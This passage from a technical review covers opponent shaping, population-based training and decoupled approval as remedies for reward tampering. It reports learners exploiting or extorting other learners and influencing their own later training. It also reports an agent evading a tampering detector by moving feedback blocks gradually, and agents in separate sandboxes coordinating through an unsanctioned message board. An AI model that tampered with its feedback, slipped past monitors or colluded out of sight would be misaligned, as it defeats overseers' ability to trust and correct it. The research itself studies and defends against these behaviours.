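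Tit-for-tat responds to the other player's moves within an episode, so a naive learner facing it can learn to cooperate from its ordinary return. The LOLA player adopts tit-for-tat because it gets credit for how its policy changes the other player's learning update.

When a LOLA player faced a naive one, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the naive player −1.54, both better than two naive players did against each other. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order LOLA player, which differentiates through an ordinary LOLA player's update. Against an ordinary LOLA player, it averaged −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, both worse than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA players averaged. They took this as preliminary evidence that LOLA doesn't lead to an arms race.

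"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" then tests LOLA in the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour. This version of LOLA needs access to the other player's parameters. When the players instead had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

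### Shaping at an equilibrium

In the tandem game, naive learning stops wherever x + y = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the naive and anticipation terms are both zero at x = y = 0.5, but the shaping term is −0.4. A LOLA rider increases x to 0.54 because its update assumes the other rider will reduce y in response. The other rider does the same with y. Using all three terms, they stop at x + y = 1.33, where their average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

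LookAhead stops at the right points but mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues combine LookAhead and LOLA in stable opponent shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. This number falls when shaping would cancel or reverse the LookAhead update, and it shrinks towards 0 as the naive gradients do. At x + y = 1.33, the LookAhead part of the gradient is 0.53 and the shaping term is −0.53. With the settings from their tandem experiment, SOS halves the shaping term, leaving a gradient of 0.27 that moves the riders back towards x + y = 1.

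Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to stable resting points of naive learning if it starts near them and the learning rate is small enough. Its average loss was 0 over 300 runs of the tandem game, and it found tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma about as often as LOLA. The shaping incentive thus disappears near a resting point but can act at full strength elsewhere, including before the learners settle on mutual defection or cooperation.

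### When both players shape

Two LOLA players also misjudge each other, because each treats the other as a naive learner. This could explain their arrogance. Each player could instead expect a LOLA update, or an update that itself expects a LOLA update, and so on, but Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) show in *COLA* that this can fail even on the tandem. With a learning rate of 1 and both forces at 0, a naive rider moves by 2, a LOLA rider by 6 and a second-order LOLA rider by 14, and the steps keep growing at higher orders.

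COLA replaces this sequence with two neural networks that output the players' updates, f₁ and f₂. Willi and colleagues train the networks until each update is close to the best response to the other:

f₁ = −η ∂L₁(x, y + f₂)/∂x,

and likewise for f₂. This needs only second derivatives and can work where the sequence diverges.

Correct expectations don't remove the arrogance, however, because even a player that correctly predicts the other's shaping gains from pushing back. Willi and colleagues prove that players with consistent updates can still move away from the tandem's resting points. At a learning rate of 0.1, one consistent pair of updates comes to rest at x + y = 1.17, which is closer to 1 than LOLA's 1.33 but still too high.

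In the prisoner's dilemma, all the methods compared learned to defect when players expected each other to take small learning steps. With larger steps, COLA learned a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat and came close to the best total reward. The difference matters more in Chicken, where two players drive at each other and both lose 100 if neither swerves. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA players averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to force the other to swerve. In a similar game, Willi and colleagues found that LOLA players crashed with the small-step approximation but swerved when the software calculated the exact loss after the other player's step. Some of LOLA's failures may therefore come from the approximation rather than the players' false beliefs about each other.

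### The same policy with different parameters

LOLA's results also depend on how a policy is parameterized. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) compares two neural networks with different weights but the same probabilities of cooperating. After a single LOLA update, their policies were very different. Another test replaced the five numbers that define each policy with mixtures of those numbers. The new parameters could still represent every policy, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat.

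Some of this sensitivity reflects a real difference, because equivalent parameters can respond differently to a gradient step, as in the abx model. A player that wants to influence a naive learner's next step needs to know about such differences. But if it has to infer the learner's policy from behaviour, it can't tell which parameters produced that policy, so the update depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

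The proposed fix, POLA, chooses a new policy that lowers the player's loss after the other player has responded, with a penalty on how far the action probabilities move. It predicts that response by assuming the other player lowers its own loss under the same kind of penalty. Because the calculation depends only on policies rather than parameters, two parameterizations of the same policy give the same result, provided there is a single best solution.

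Solving the problem exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solution with repeated gradient steps. With neural networks, this approximation found tit-for-tat in settings where LOLA failed. They also tested policies that could use the whole history of play, using DiCE to estimate the gradients for both POLA and LOLA. POLA players almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a player that always defected, whereas LOLA players often learned to defect all the time. POLA usually needs many simulated games for each update.

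### Shaping without higher derivatives

All the methods above need a formula for the other learner's update. Lu and colleagues removed this requirement by turning a series of updates into a new game. In their method, M-FOS, a "meta-policy" chooses the player's policy for one whole episode of the original game. The opponent then updates its policy, and the meta-policy chooses again. The meta-policy's return is the total reward over 100 episodes. Lu and colleagues trained the meta-policy with the policy-gradient algorithm PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which needs no derivatives.

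PPO's credit has the form E[G₂S₁], as in the derivative over the whole of training. The later returns already reflect how the opponent has learned, so PPO doesn't need a model of why they rose. LOLA calculates in advance how the opponent's update will depend on a policy, while M-FOS learns the result by trial and error. Removing second derivatives therefore doesn't remove the incentive to shape the opponent's learning, and can even extend it over more updates, since M-FOS assigns credit over 100 updates and basic LOLA over one.

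In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the average rewards were:

| Match | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| **LOLA against naive** | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **M-FOS against naive** | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| **M-FOS against LOLA** | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| **M-FOS against M-FOS** | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner would have scored at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a policy that made cooperating worthwhile again. This exploited the time gradient steps take to reach the best reply. Lu and colleagues also tried an opponent that always played the best reply to M-FOS's next policy. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to extortion, in which the opponent does best by cooperating but the extortioner takes most of the gain.

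These results also weaken the early evidence that LOLA is hard to exploit, though they depend on the optimizer. The table gives the better result of the two algorithms. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with the genetic algorithm, but training with PPO led to mutual cooperation at about −1.02. Two M-FOS players cooperated after training that began against naive learners and gradually switched to playing each other.

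In these small games, M-FOS had access to both players' policies. In the Coin Game it had only past play, yet it scored 44.26 against a PPO learner's −24.62. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) introduces *Shaper*, which simplifies M-FOS by merging its two levels into one policy with a long memory.

### The learning-aware policy gradient

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) also use a single policy that remembers many episodes, but train it with a policy gradient. They argue that earlier methods of this kind weighted rewards wrongly when the other learner trains on batches of games. If a naive learner plays B games at once and then updates, an action in one game has only a small influence on the update, but the update changes the learner's play in all B games.

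Their rule, COALA-PG, multiplies the score of each action by

(1/B)(rest of this episode's reward in the same game + later episodes' rewards in all B games).

Suppose that an agent plays 100 games at once and that a cooperative move costs it 1 in one of them. The opponent's update then brings the agent 0.02 more in every game, or 2 in total. COALA-PG gives the move a weight of (−1 + 2)/100 = +0.01. An estimator that follows only the game in which the agent made the move gives it −1 + 0.02 = −0.98, which discourages it. Neither estimator differentiates through the opponent's update. They differ in which rewards multiply the gradient of the move's log-probability.

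Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG first induced cooperation and then exploited it towards the end of the series. Agents trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. This result is less favourable to M-FOS than those of Lu and colleagues, who used simpler policies and exact returns.

Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents cooperated with each other when trained against a mixture of naive learners and other learning-aware agents, but defected when the group had no naive learners. The proposed explanation is that naive learners can be shaped towards cooperation, which makes reciprocity and extortion profitable, while two agents that try to extort each other do better by cooperating. This may also explain why the training schedule for M-FOS helped.

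It may also explain why LOLA players cooperate. A LOLA player simulates a naive learner that starts from the other player's current policy. After a few simulated updates, this learner still resembles the other LOLA player, and both players learn to cooperate. After many, it is a naive learner that is easy to shape, and both players try to extort each other and end up with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that a policy trained with 20 simulated updates extorted a new naive learner.

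Similar behaviour appeared in a simulated orchard where apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and where players can temporarily freeze each other. COALA-PG agents got naive players to do more of the cleaning and to freeze others less often. The naive players still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods.

### Paying other learners, and shaping language models

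An agent can also shape another learner by giving it rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) gives each agent a function that rewards the others, and trains this function through the recipients' updates to increase the giver's return. This resembles the learned bonuses in meta-gradient reinforcement learning, except that the bonus serves the giver's interests rather than the recipient's.

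*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025) applies model-free shaping to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Its agents steered other learning language models towards exploitable behaviour in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. Shaping improved the joint outcome in the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, and in a cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma. As with M-FOS, crediting an agent for its influence on another learner's updates led to exploitation in some games and cooperation in others.

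### When the other learner is a later version of oneself

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combine influence on one's own learning and on others' learning in a single formula. Their method, Meta-MAPG, chooses an agent's initial parameters for their effect on returns after one or more updates by everyone. The gradient multiplies a later return by the sum of three terms:

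- **Current policy:** the score of the agent's first episode.
- **Own learning:** how the initial parameters change the agent's later policies.
- **Peer learning:** how the initial parameters change the other agents' later policies.

An earlier method, Meta-PG, lacks the peer-learning term because it treats the others' learning as independent of the agent. A game that Kim and colleagues use shows what this can cost. The agent earns xy and its opponent earns −xy, and the agent's score is its reward after both have taken one gradient step. Suppose y starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent's parameter becomes x + 0.5 and the opponent's becomes 1 − 0.5x, so the agent's later reward is

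(x + 0.5)(1 − 0.5x).

The reward is highest at x = 0.75, where it equals 0.78. Meta-PG treats the second factor as a constant, so it keeps raising x until that factor reaches zero at x = 2, where the reward is also 0. The peer-learning term adds the derivative of the second factor, which Meta-PG leaves out.

Influence on a peer's learning doesn't always appear in the peer-learning term. If the peer's update is computed as an exact gradient of expected reward, as in LOLA, the influence appears as a derivative through the update. If the update depends on recorded actions, as in COALA-PG, the score-function term for the first episode can account for the influence instead. Deleting the peer-learning term may therefore leave some of the incentive in place.

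*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) reinterprets the own-learning and peer-learning terms as a possible way to steer a group of learners into the basin of a particular equilibrium, the region from which ordinary learning leads to that equilibrium. If this works, a short period of shaping could determine the outcome of a much longer period of ordinary training.

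When both players in self-play share the same weights, the peer's later parameters are also the agent's own. The peer-learning term then rewards the present parameters for influencing the agent's own future training, even if the designer added the term only to encourage cooperation between players. This is an inference from the formula rather than an experimental result.

The behaviour this incentive favours depends on who keeps learning and whose reward counts. If both players update together in a symmetric game, they earn the same on average, so the agent gains by becoming a policy that does well against itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that could mean reciprocating now so that the next update makes both players more cooperative. If instead the agent stays frozen while a copy of it keeps learning from their games, and only the frozen agent's reward counts, the agent has the same incentive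 as M-FOS against a naive learner. It could then gain by training the copy to be easy to exploit.

Ordinary self-play with a first-order policy gradient creates neither incentive, even if the players share weights, as long as each player's return ends with the episode and nothing else credits it with later rewards. But if the agent remembers earlier episodes and its return covers a series of episodes, with updates to its copy in between, a first-order policy gradient can give the agent credit for what the copy learns.

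## Population-based training and other outer loops that select learners

M-FOS rewarded an agent for shaping another learner without differentiating through that learner's updates. An outer loop that trains several learners side by side and copies those that score best can reward a learner for influencing its own future just as simply. If a learner scores well now because of something it did ten episodes ago, the outer loop copies the parameters behind that earlier behaviour too.

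### Copying weights as well as settings

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. Population-based training (PBT) gives every learner its own weights and its own hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Each learner then repeats a cycle:

1. Train with ordinary gradient updates for a set interval.
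2. Measure the learner's performance and rank it against the others.
3. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random learner from the top 20%.
4. Change the copied hyperparameters slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

The measure in step 2 doesn't have to be differentiable and can differ from the loss that step 1 lowers. In a small example, the true score is 1.2 − a² − b², and two learners start at a = b = 0.9. One learner's loss penalizes only a and the other's only b. When trained alone, each learner scores about 0.4 because one of its parameters never moves. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its own loss, the pair reaches the maximum score, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

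In meta-gradient reinforcement learning, the outer gradient changes only the meta-parameters, but PBT copies the policy, so the policy's weights get credit for whatever raised the score. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues scored agents on their last ten episodes. If the environment's state had carried over between those episodes, an action in the first could have raised the score by improving results in the other nine. They also observed that agents that got lucky while exploring spread quickly through the population, so selection credited weights for the data they happened to collect. On a set of 3D tasks, PBT raised average performance from 93% to 106% of the human level. Copying only weights or only hyperparameters helped less than copying both.

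PBT has seen little use in training language models, according to Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They applied a version of it to eight copies of a model with 4 billion parameters. These are the average test accuracies on logic puzzles late in training:

| Method | Well-tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
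| **Eight independent runs** | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| **Copying only** | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| **Copying and changing settings** | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Copying accounted for most of the improvement in both columns. A learner can't influence its future training through the environment here, because one puzzle doesn't affect the next. But it can still do so through its data, because it trains on its own answers, and the outer loop would copy a learner whose answers made unusually good training data.

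### A prediction that pays off a round later

Krueger and colleagues first tested whether PBT reveals cross-episode incentives in supervised learning. Their learner receives no input and makes two predictions per round. Both targets vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction of each in the current round is 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first target will be exactly 0 in the next round.

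A second prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second target from 1 to 1.25, but it removes the variance of the first target a round later. If that variance is 1, the total error per round falls from 2 to 1.25. Ordinary SGD passed the test. Because the benefit comes in a later round, its average gradient always pulls the second prediction towards 0.

When Krueger and colleagues added PBT with large populations, the learners often failed. The outer loop tuned the learning rate and scored each learner by its loss in the last round of the interval. A prediction of 0.4 brings no benefit, so some learners' predictions had to exceed 0.5 before selection could favour those learners. Noise in the targets probably pushed them above 0.5, since a high learning rate lets a few large values move the prediction a long way.

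### Population size and interval

The second test was the game against one's own past, in which cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0 learned to defect, as intended, but when PBT was added, learners often cooperated most of the time.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 and found that PBT produced cooperation only with large enough populations and short enough intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can copy. A short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy and the inner loop less time to push the copies back towards defecting.

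*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of PBT, describes the other extreme, in which weights train much faster than selection acts, so the population's evolution reduces to selection on hyperparameters. In the game, every learner would then go back to defecting before the next selection, whichever weights the outer loop had copied.

The finding about short intervals seems to conflict with *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025), which argues that frequent selection makes PBT short-sighted. Frequent selection, like a short unroll, favours lowering the learning rate too early. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) makes the same criticism and notes that good hand-designed schedules keep the learning rate high for much longer.

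The two findings are compatible because cooperators in the game benefit after a single round. If the benefit took 100 rounds to arrive, frequent selection could remove the cooperators before they received it. They might still survive, because PBT replaces only the bottom fifth of learners, and one that loses little enough by cooperating can stay out of that group through several selections.

Doulazmi and colleagues propose four groups of eight learners. Selection happens once in the slowest group for every 50 times in the fastest, and the groups exchange learners. The method improved long-run performance on simulated robots, even when the hyperparameters stayed fixed. It also lengthens the period over which a learner's influence on its own future can benefit it.

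### Credit through correlation

PBT produced cooperation even with an interval of one round, when the outer loop selects learners on a single reward. Cooperating lowers that reward, and the benefit comes only in the next round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT still favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is now receiving the benefit of that earlier choice.

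Suppose half of a large population cooperates 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The table shows how often each kind of learner gets each reward:

| Last round, this round | Reward | Mostly cooperative | Mostly defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated, defects** | 1/2 | 9% | 9% |
| **Cooperated, cooperates** | 0 | 81% | 1% |
| **Defected, defects** | −1/2 | 1% | 81% |
| **Defected, cooperates** | −1 | 9% | 9% |

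The top fifth contains every learner with a reward of 1/2, and the remaining places go to learners with a reward of 0, nearly all of which mostly cooperate. Similarly, the bottom fifth fills up with learners that mostly defect. A single selection therefore raises the share of mostly cooperative learners from 50% to 61%.

In a policy gradient, the extra 1 from the last round cancels on average, but PBT compares whole learners with different pasts. In general, if w is the number of copies a learner leaves (on average 1) and z is any trait, one selection changes the population's average z by

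Cov(w, z),

the covariance of the two. It makes no difference to this quantity whether the trait caused the high score or merely accompanied it. In the example, with z equal to 1 for mostly cooperative learners and 0 for the rest, the covariance is 0.107, which is the rise from 50% to 61%.

Krueger and colleagues also work through an example with five agents and no inner loop. All five cooperate until agent 1 switches to defecting. After every round, the lowest scorer copies the policy of the highest:

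| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Agent 2 copies agent 1 and becomes a defector |
| **2** | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Agent 1 copies agent 2, which changes nothing |
| **3** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator |
| **4** | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | Agent 1 copies a cooperator again |
| **5** | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator |
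| **6** | 0 | −1 | 0 | Agent 2 copies a cooperator again |
| **7** | 0 | 0 | 0 | All five cooperate |

The paper follows the first two rounds and then says that the cycle repeats, which contradicts its own reward table. Under that table, a defector beats the cooperators only in its first round. Both defectors earn −1/2 in the third round, and defection dies out from there.

Selection after every round can preserve and spread cooperation that has already lasted a few rounds, but it can't easily start it. A single agent that starts cooperating among defectors earns −1 in its first round, so it immediately copies a defector. This may be another reason why large populations failed more often, since they begin with more learners that cooperate often.

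### Separating the two mechanisms

PBT could thus reveal the incentive by optimizing over a longer horizon than the inner loop or by exploiting the correlation. Krueger and colleagues tested two other algorithms, each able to use only one of these mechanisms.

The first had an outer loop made of REINFORCE, which adjusted the parameters to increase the total reward of the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. For a learner with a constant probability of cooperating, the derivative of this total is

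(T − 1) − T/2,

because every round brings the cost but the benefit of the last one falls outside the window. The result is −1/2 for T = 1 and +4 for T = 10. At T = 2 it is 0, so by this calculation cooperating only starts to pay at T = 3. PBT needed no such window, which supports the view that it also uses the correlation.

The second algorithm, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, values each action by its average immediate reward. If the previous action were cooperation half the time and defection half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. When such an agent tries defecting after a run of cooperation, it first earns 1/2 and may switch to defecting. Each further defection then earns −1/2, and the agent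 switches back once the average reward for defecting falls below the average for cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and both averages stayed near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. Cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 rounds. However, Krueger and colleagues had given the agent a favourable start, with one artificial memory of defecting and receiving −1/2, and a first round that followed a cooperation. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice.

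### Readers who become easier to predict

The simulated news site is the closest of these experiments to a real application. It has ten types of reader and ten types of article, and a small neural network predicts what each visitor will click. The articles shown change both what readers like and which readers return.

Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the readership, and repeated this 20 times with and without population-based training (PBT). The outer loop compared accuracy every ten steps and copied only weights, not hyperparameters. A recommender that received new weights kept its own readers, so selection could pass on a tendency to change readers but not the changed readership itself.

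With PBT, accuracy rose faster, and readership and interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. Accurate recommenders might change their readers more for reasons unrelated to the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. The recommenders trained with PBT caused less change than the others below about 60% accuracy and more change above it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong predictors can act on the incentive.

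That comparison doesn't fully separate cause from effect, because a narrower readership is easier to predict and so raises accuracy by itself. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the site started with roughly equal numbers of each reader type and when the readership changed faster than readers' interests. In the simulation, every article shown increases interest in its topic, so some change was inevitable even without PBT. The evidence is only that PBT increased it.

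Later work on PBT by Doulazmi and colleagues and by Xu, Petrenko and colleagues measured performance rather than cross-episode incentives, so the evidence that selection reveals such incentives still comes mainly from small simulations. A larger test could let language models leave notes that make later tasks easier, but writing them would slightly reduce performance on the current task. If models left more notes when an outer loop copied weights than when they trained independently, selection would be the likely cause.

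### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates still gives up a reward of 1/2, but the next learner to arrive in that copy receives the benefit.

Without swapping, a learner that cooperates with a constant probability c earns c/2 − 1/2 per round on average. With swapping, it earns

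p − c/2 − 1/2,

where p is the probability that the previous occupant cooperated. The slope in c changes from +1/2 to −1/2. Under PBT, the cooperator also raises the score of a rival, which makes it more likely to lose its place.

In both tests, swapping brought undesired behaviour close to the level without an outer loop. In Q-learning, no agent still cooperated most of the time. Swapping worked less well in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and selection after every round, cooperation still reached 20%. Learners may have been following their own copies. If the rotation always puts the same learner one step ahead, and PBT has given both the same weights, then p rises with c and the correlation returns. This is far more likely among ten learners than among a thousand.

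In the recommender simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how much readers changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the readership had diverged, so a recommender that suited one copy might do badly in the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for that setting. Using it with real readers would pose a further problem, because a news site can't make 20 identical copies of its readership.

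The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which designers can't take for granted. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

### Habits or goals

Researchers disagree about what kind of model this selection would produce. Some expect that an outer loop that keeps the models with the most reward over many episodes will eventually produce models that aim at long-run reward. Others reply that it only preserves behaviour similar to what was rewarded before. A recommender could keep showing articles that narrow its readership, without predicting any effect on its readers, because the outer loop copied earlier recommenders that showed such articles.

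Those who expect selection to produce models with goals answer that planning has an advantage. When conditions change, a model that predicts the consequences of its actions can adjust at once, while a model with fixed habits does badly until the outer loop replaces it. But this advantage depends on making accurate predictions without too much computation. Even in Go, where the rules are simple and fully known, strong programs misjudge some positions in ways that opponents can exploit.

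The game can't show whether a learner invests in later episodes out of habit or because it predicts the benefit, since its policy is a single number that receives no information and can't represent a plan. A capable language model would allow a better test. Researchers could train the model with an outer loop, then tell it that the world will reset when the current episode ends. A model that had been investing because it predicted the benefit should stop, whereas one acting out of habit would probably continue. The difference matters after training because a habit may appear only in situations that resemble those in training, while a goal could lead the model to find new ways of influencing the future that no outer loop rewarded.

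### Engineers as an outer loop

PBT automates what engineers also do by hand when they compare training runs, keep the settings that worked and restart failed runs from a good checkpoint. If they judge runs by results that span many episodes, their choices also favour influence across episodes. Suppose a company picks the version of its assistant whose users are most likely to return the following month. It then selects for effects that outlast any single conversation, even if each training update used only the rating of one conversation.

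Selection by engineers is much weaker than PBT. Choosing the best of 16 runs provides at most four bits of information. In the recommender simulation, PBT replaced up to four of the 20 learners every ten steps, or 100 rounds of selection in 1,000 steps. Nobody has established whether engineers' few choices are enough to produce a noticeable cross-episode incentive.

The effect of an outer loop also depends on what it carries over from one run to the next. A loop that reuses only the settings and trains new weights selects settings, while one that continues from the best checkpoint selects the policy's weights. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues compared these options on a mixture of reasoning tasks. New runs that used the population's final settings did better than runs with the original settings, but not as well as the population itself. Continuing from trained weights preserved something that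 the final settings alone could not reproduce, and it could preserve a tendency to influence later episodes in the same way.

Context swapping would not prevent this if the engineers compared whole populations. Swapping passes the benefit of cooperation to another learner but leaves the population's total unchanged, so a population of cooperators would still score higher and the engineers would keep it.

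## Decoupled approval

Context swapping works when the benefit of an action arrives in a later round, after the learner has moved to another environment. But some actions benefit the learner immediately by corrupting their own feedback. Suppose a user rates everything an assistant does, and the assistant can alter the rating form so that every rating comes out as five stars. Altering the form then also gets five stars, so even a first-order policy gradient with one-step episodes reinforces it.

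*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) defines tampering as an agent interfering with whatever communicates its objective and then pursuing the corrupted objective. Tampering differs from a badly chosen reward, where the feedback arrives intact but doesn't capture what the designer wanted. In the paper's formalism, the learner submits a query k, the supervisor gives the true feedback d, and the learner observes c(s′, k, d), where s′ is the state of the world after the learner's action. That state includes the supervisor's mind, so an assistant can also corrupt the feedback by getting its user hooked on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy.

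### Acting on one sample, learning from another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a small change to the policy gradient. The feedback is approval, a rating of how desirable an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. The learner can therefore use a discount factor of 0. Each step works as follows:

1. The learner observes the state s and draws two actions, a and k, independently from its policy.
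2. It carries out a, which takes the world to the state s′.
3. The supervisor rates k as a choice in the state s, and the learner receives this rating, possibly corrupted.
4. The learner updates the probability of k in proportion to the rating it received. The action a doesn't enter the update.

Let δ(s, k) be the true rating, and suppose that tampering adds an amount c(s′) that doesn't depend on k. The average update, before the learning rate, is

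E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into a product of averages because s′ depends on a, and the learner drew a and k independently. The score ∇log π averages to zero, so the term vanishes. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted ratings.

In the ordinary version, k and a are the same action. The corruption and the score then vary together, so the term doesn't split. It equals the gradient of the expected corruption, and the policy learns to increase the corruption.

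### A button that adds ten points

An example by Uesato and colleagues has two actions, which we can call working and pressing a button. The true rating is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to whatever rating the learner receives. Suppose the learner chooses each action half the time and has one parameter, and increasing it makes pressing more likely. The score is then +1/2 for pressing and −1/2 for working.

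Without decoupling, pressing contributes 10 × 1/2 = 5 to the update and working contributes 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5. The average is +2.25, so the learner presses more. With decoupling, there are four equally likely cases:

| | Supervisor rates pressing | Supervisor rates working | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner presses** | +5 | −5.5 | −0.25 |
| **Learner works** | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The average is −0.25, the same as if the button did nothing. The button raises the rating of whichever action the supervisor happens to judge, so it gives neither action an advantage.

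The corruption still adds noise. The standard deviation of a single update rises from 0.25 to about 3.7, so the learner would need about 220 times as many samples for the same precision. The learner also presses the button less only because the supervisor prefers that it work, not because the method penalizes tampering itself. If the supervisor saw nothing wrong with pressing the button and rated both actions 1, the average update would be zero.

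### Why Q-learning needs a correction

In the Q-learning version, the learner moves its value for the judged action towards the rating it receives, and usually picks the action with the highest value. Drawing a and k separately isn't enough here. Suppose the learner currently prefers pressing and picks its preferred action 90% of the time. The corruption then averages 9, so the value of pressing drifts towards 9 and the value of working towards 10.

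Once the value of working exceeds the value of pressing, the learner presses only 10% of the time and the corruption averages 1. The learner now updates the value of working 90% of the time, so that value quickly falls towards 2. The value of pressing falls much more slowly because the learner seldom updates it, so pressing soon has the higher value again. The two draws are independent at any given moment, but they are correlated over the course of training because both depend on the changing policy. A similar correlation sustained cooperation when Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.

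Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing each action's learning rate by the probability of judging that action. Rarely judged actions then get larger updates, so all values move at the same average pace. They prove that the difference between any two values converges to the difference in true approval. In 98 of 100 runs of the two-action example from random starting values, the corrected learner chose working more than 80% of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

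Another experiment used 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The decoupled policy gradient reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own return in all of them, compared with 35% for the ordinary version.

### Feedback stored in blocks

REALab tests tampering in a simulated 3D world with no separate reward channel. The distance between two blocks encodes each piece of feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later readings. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

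Uesato and colleagues took their approval ratings from a network already trained on the true rewards. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The results are averages over two training runs:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary RL, secure reward** | 6% | 14.8 |
| **Ordinary RL** | 78% | 1.0 |
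| **Ordinary RL with a tampering detector** | 84% | 1.2 |
| **Approval, Q-learning** | 26% | 9.5 |
| **Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected** | 19% | 10.2 |
| **Decoupled approval, Q-learning** | 12% | 11.9 |
| **Approval, policy gradient** | 18% | 13.4 |
| **Decoupled approval, policy gradient** | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with secure reward had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate reflects accidental contact with the blocks. The decoupled policy gradient matched that rate.

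Much of the improvement came from optimizing approval one step at a time. The ordinary RL agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agent collected apples and tampered only when it happened to be next to a block, because it got no credit for creating a later opportunity to tamper. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering, but for the policy gradient it raised the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between runs.

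In another task, where Uesato and colleagues used ratings that discouraged tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Only one task therefore provides evidence that decoupling itself helps in a 3D world.

The detector had looked reliable. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent that was not used to train it. But when an agent was trained against the detector, with detected tampering penalized and the episode ended early, the agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered without triggering an early end in 46% of episodes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found the same weakness in language models. Penalties stopped the exploits that a monitor detected, but the models still learned exploits it missed.

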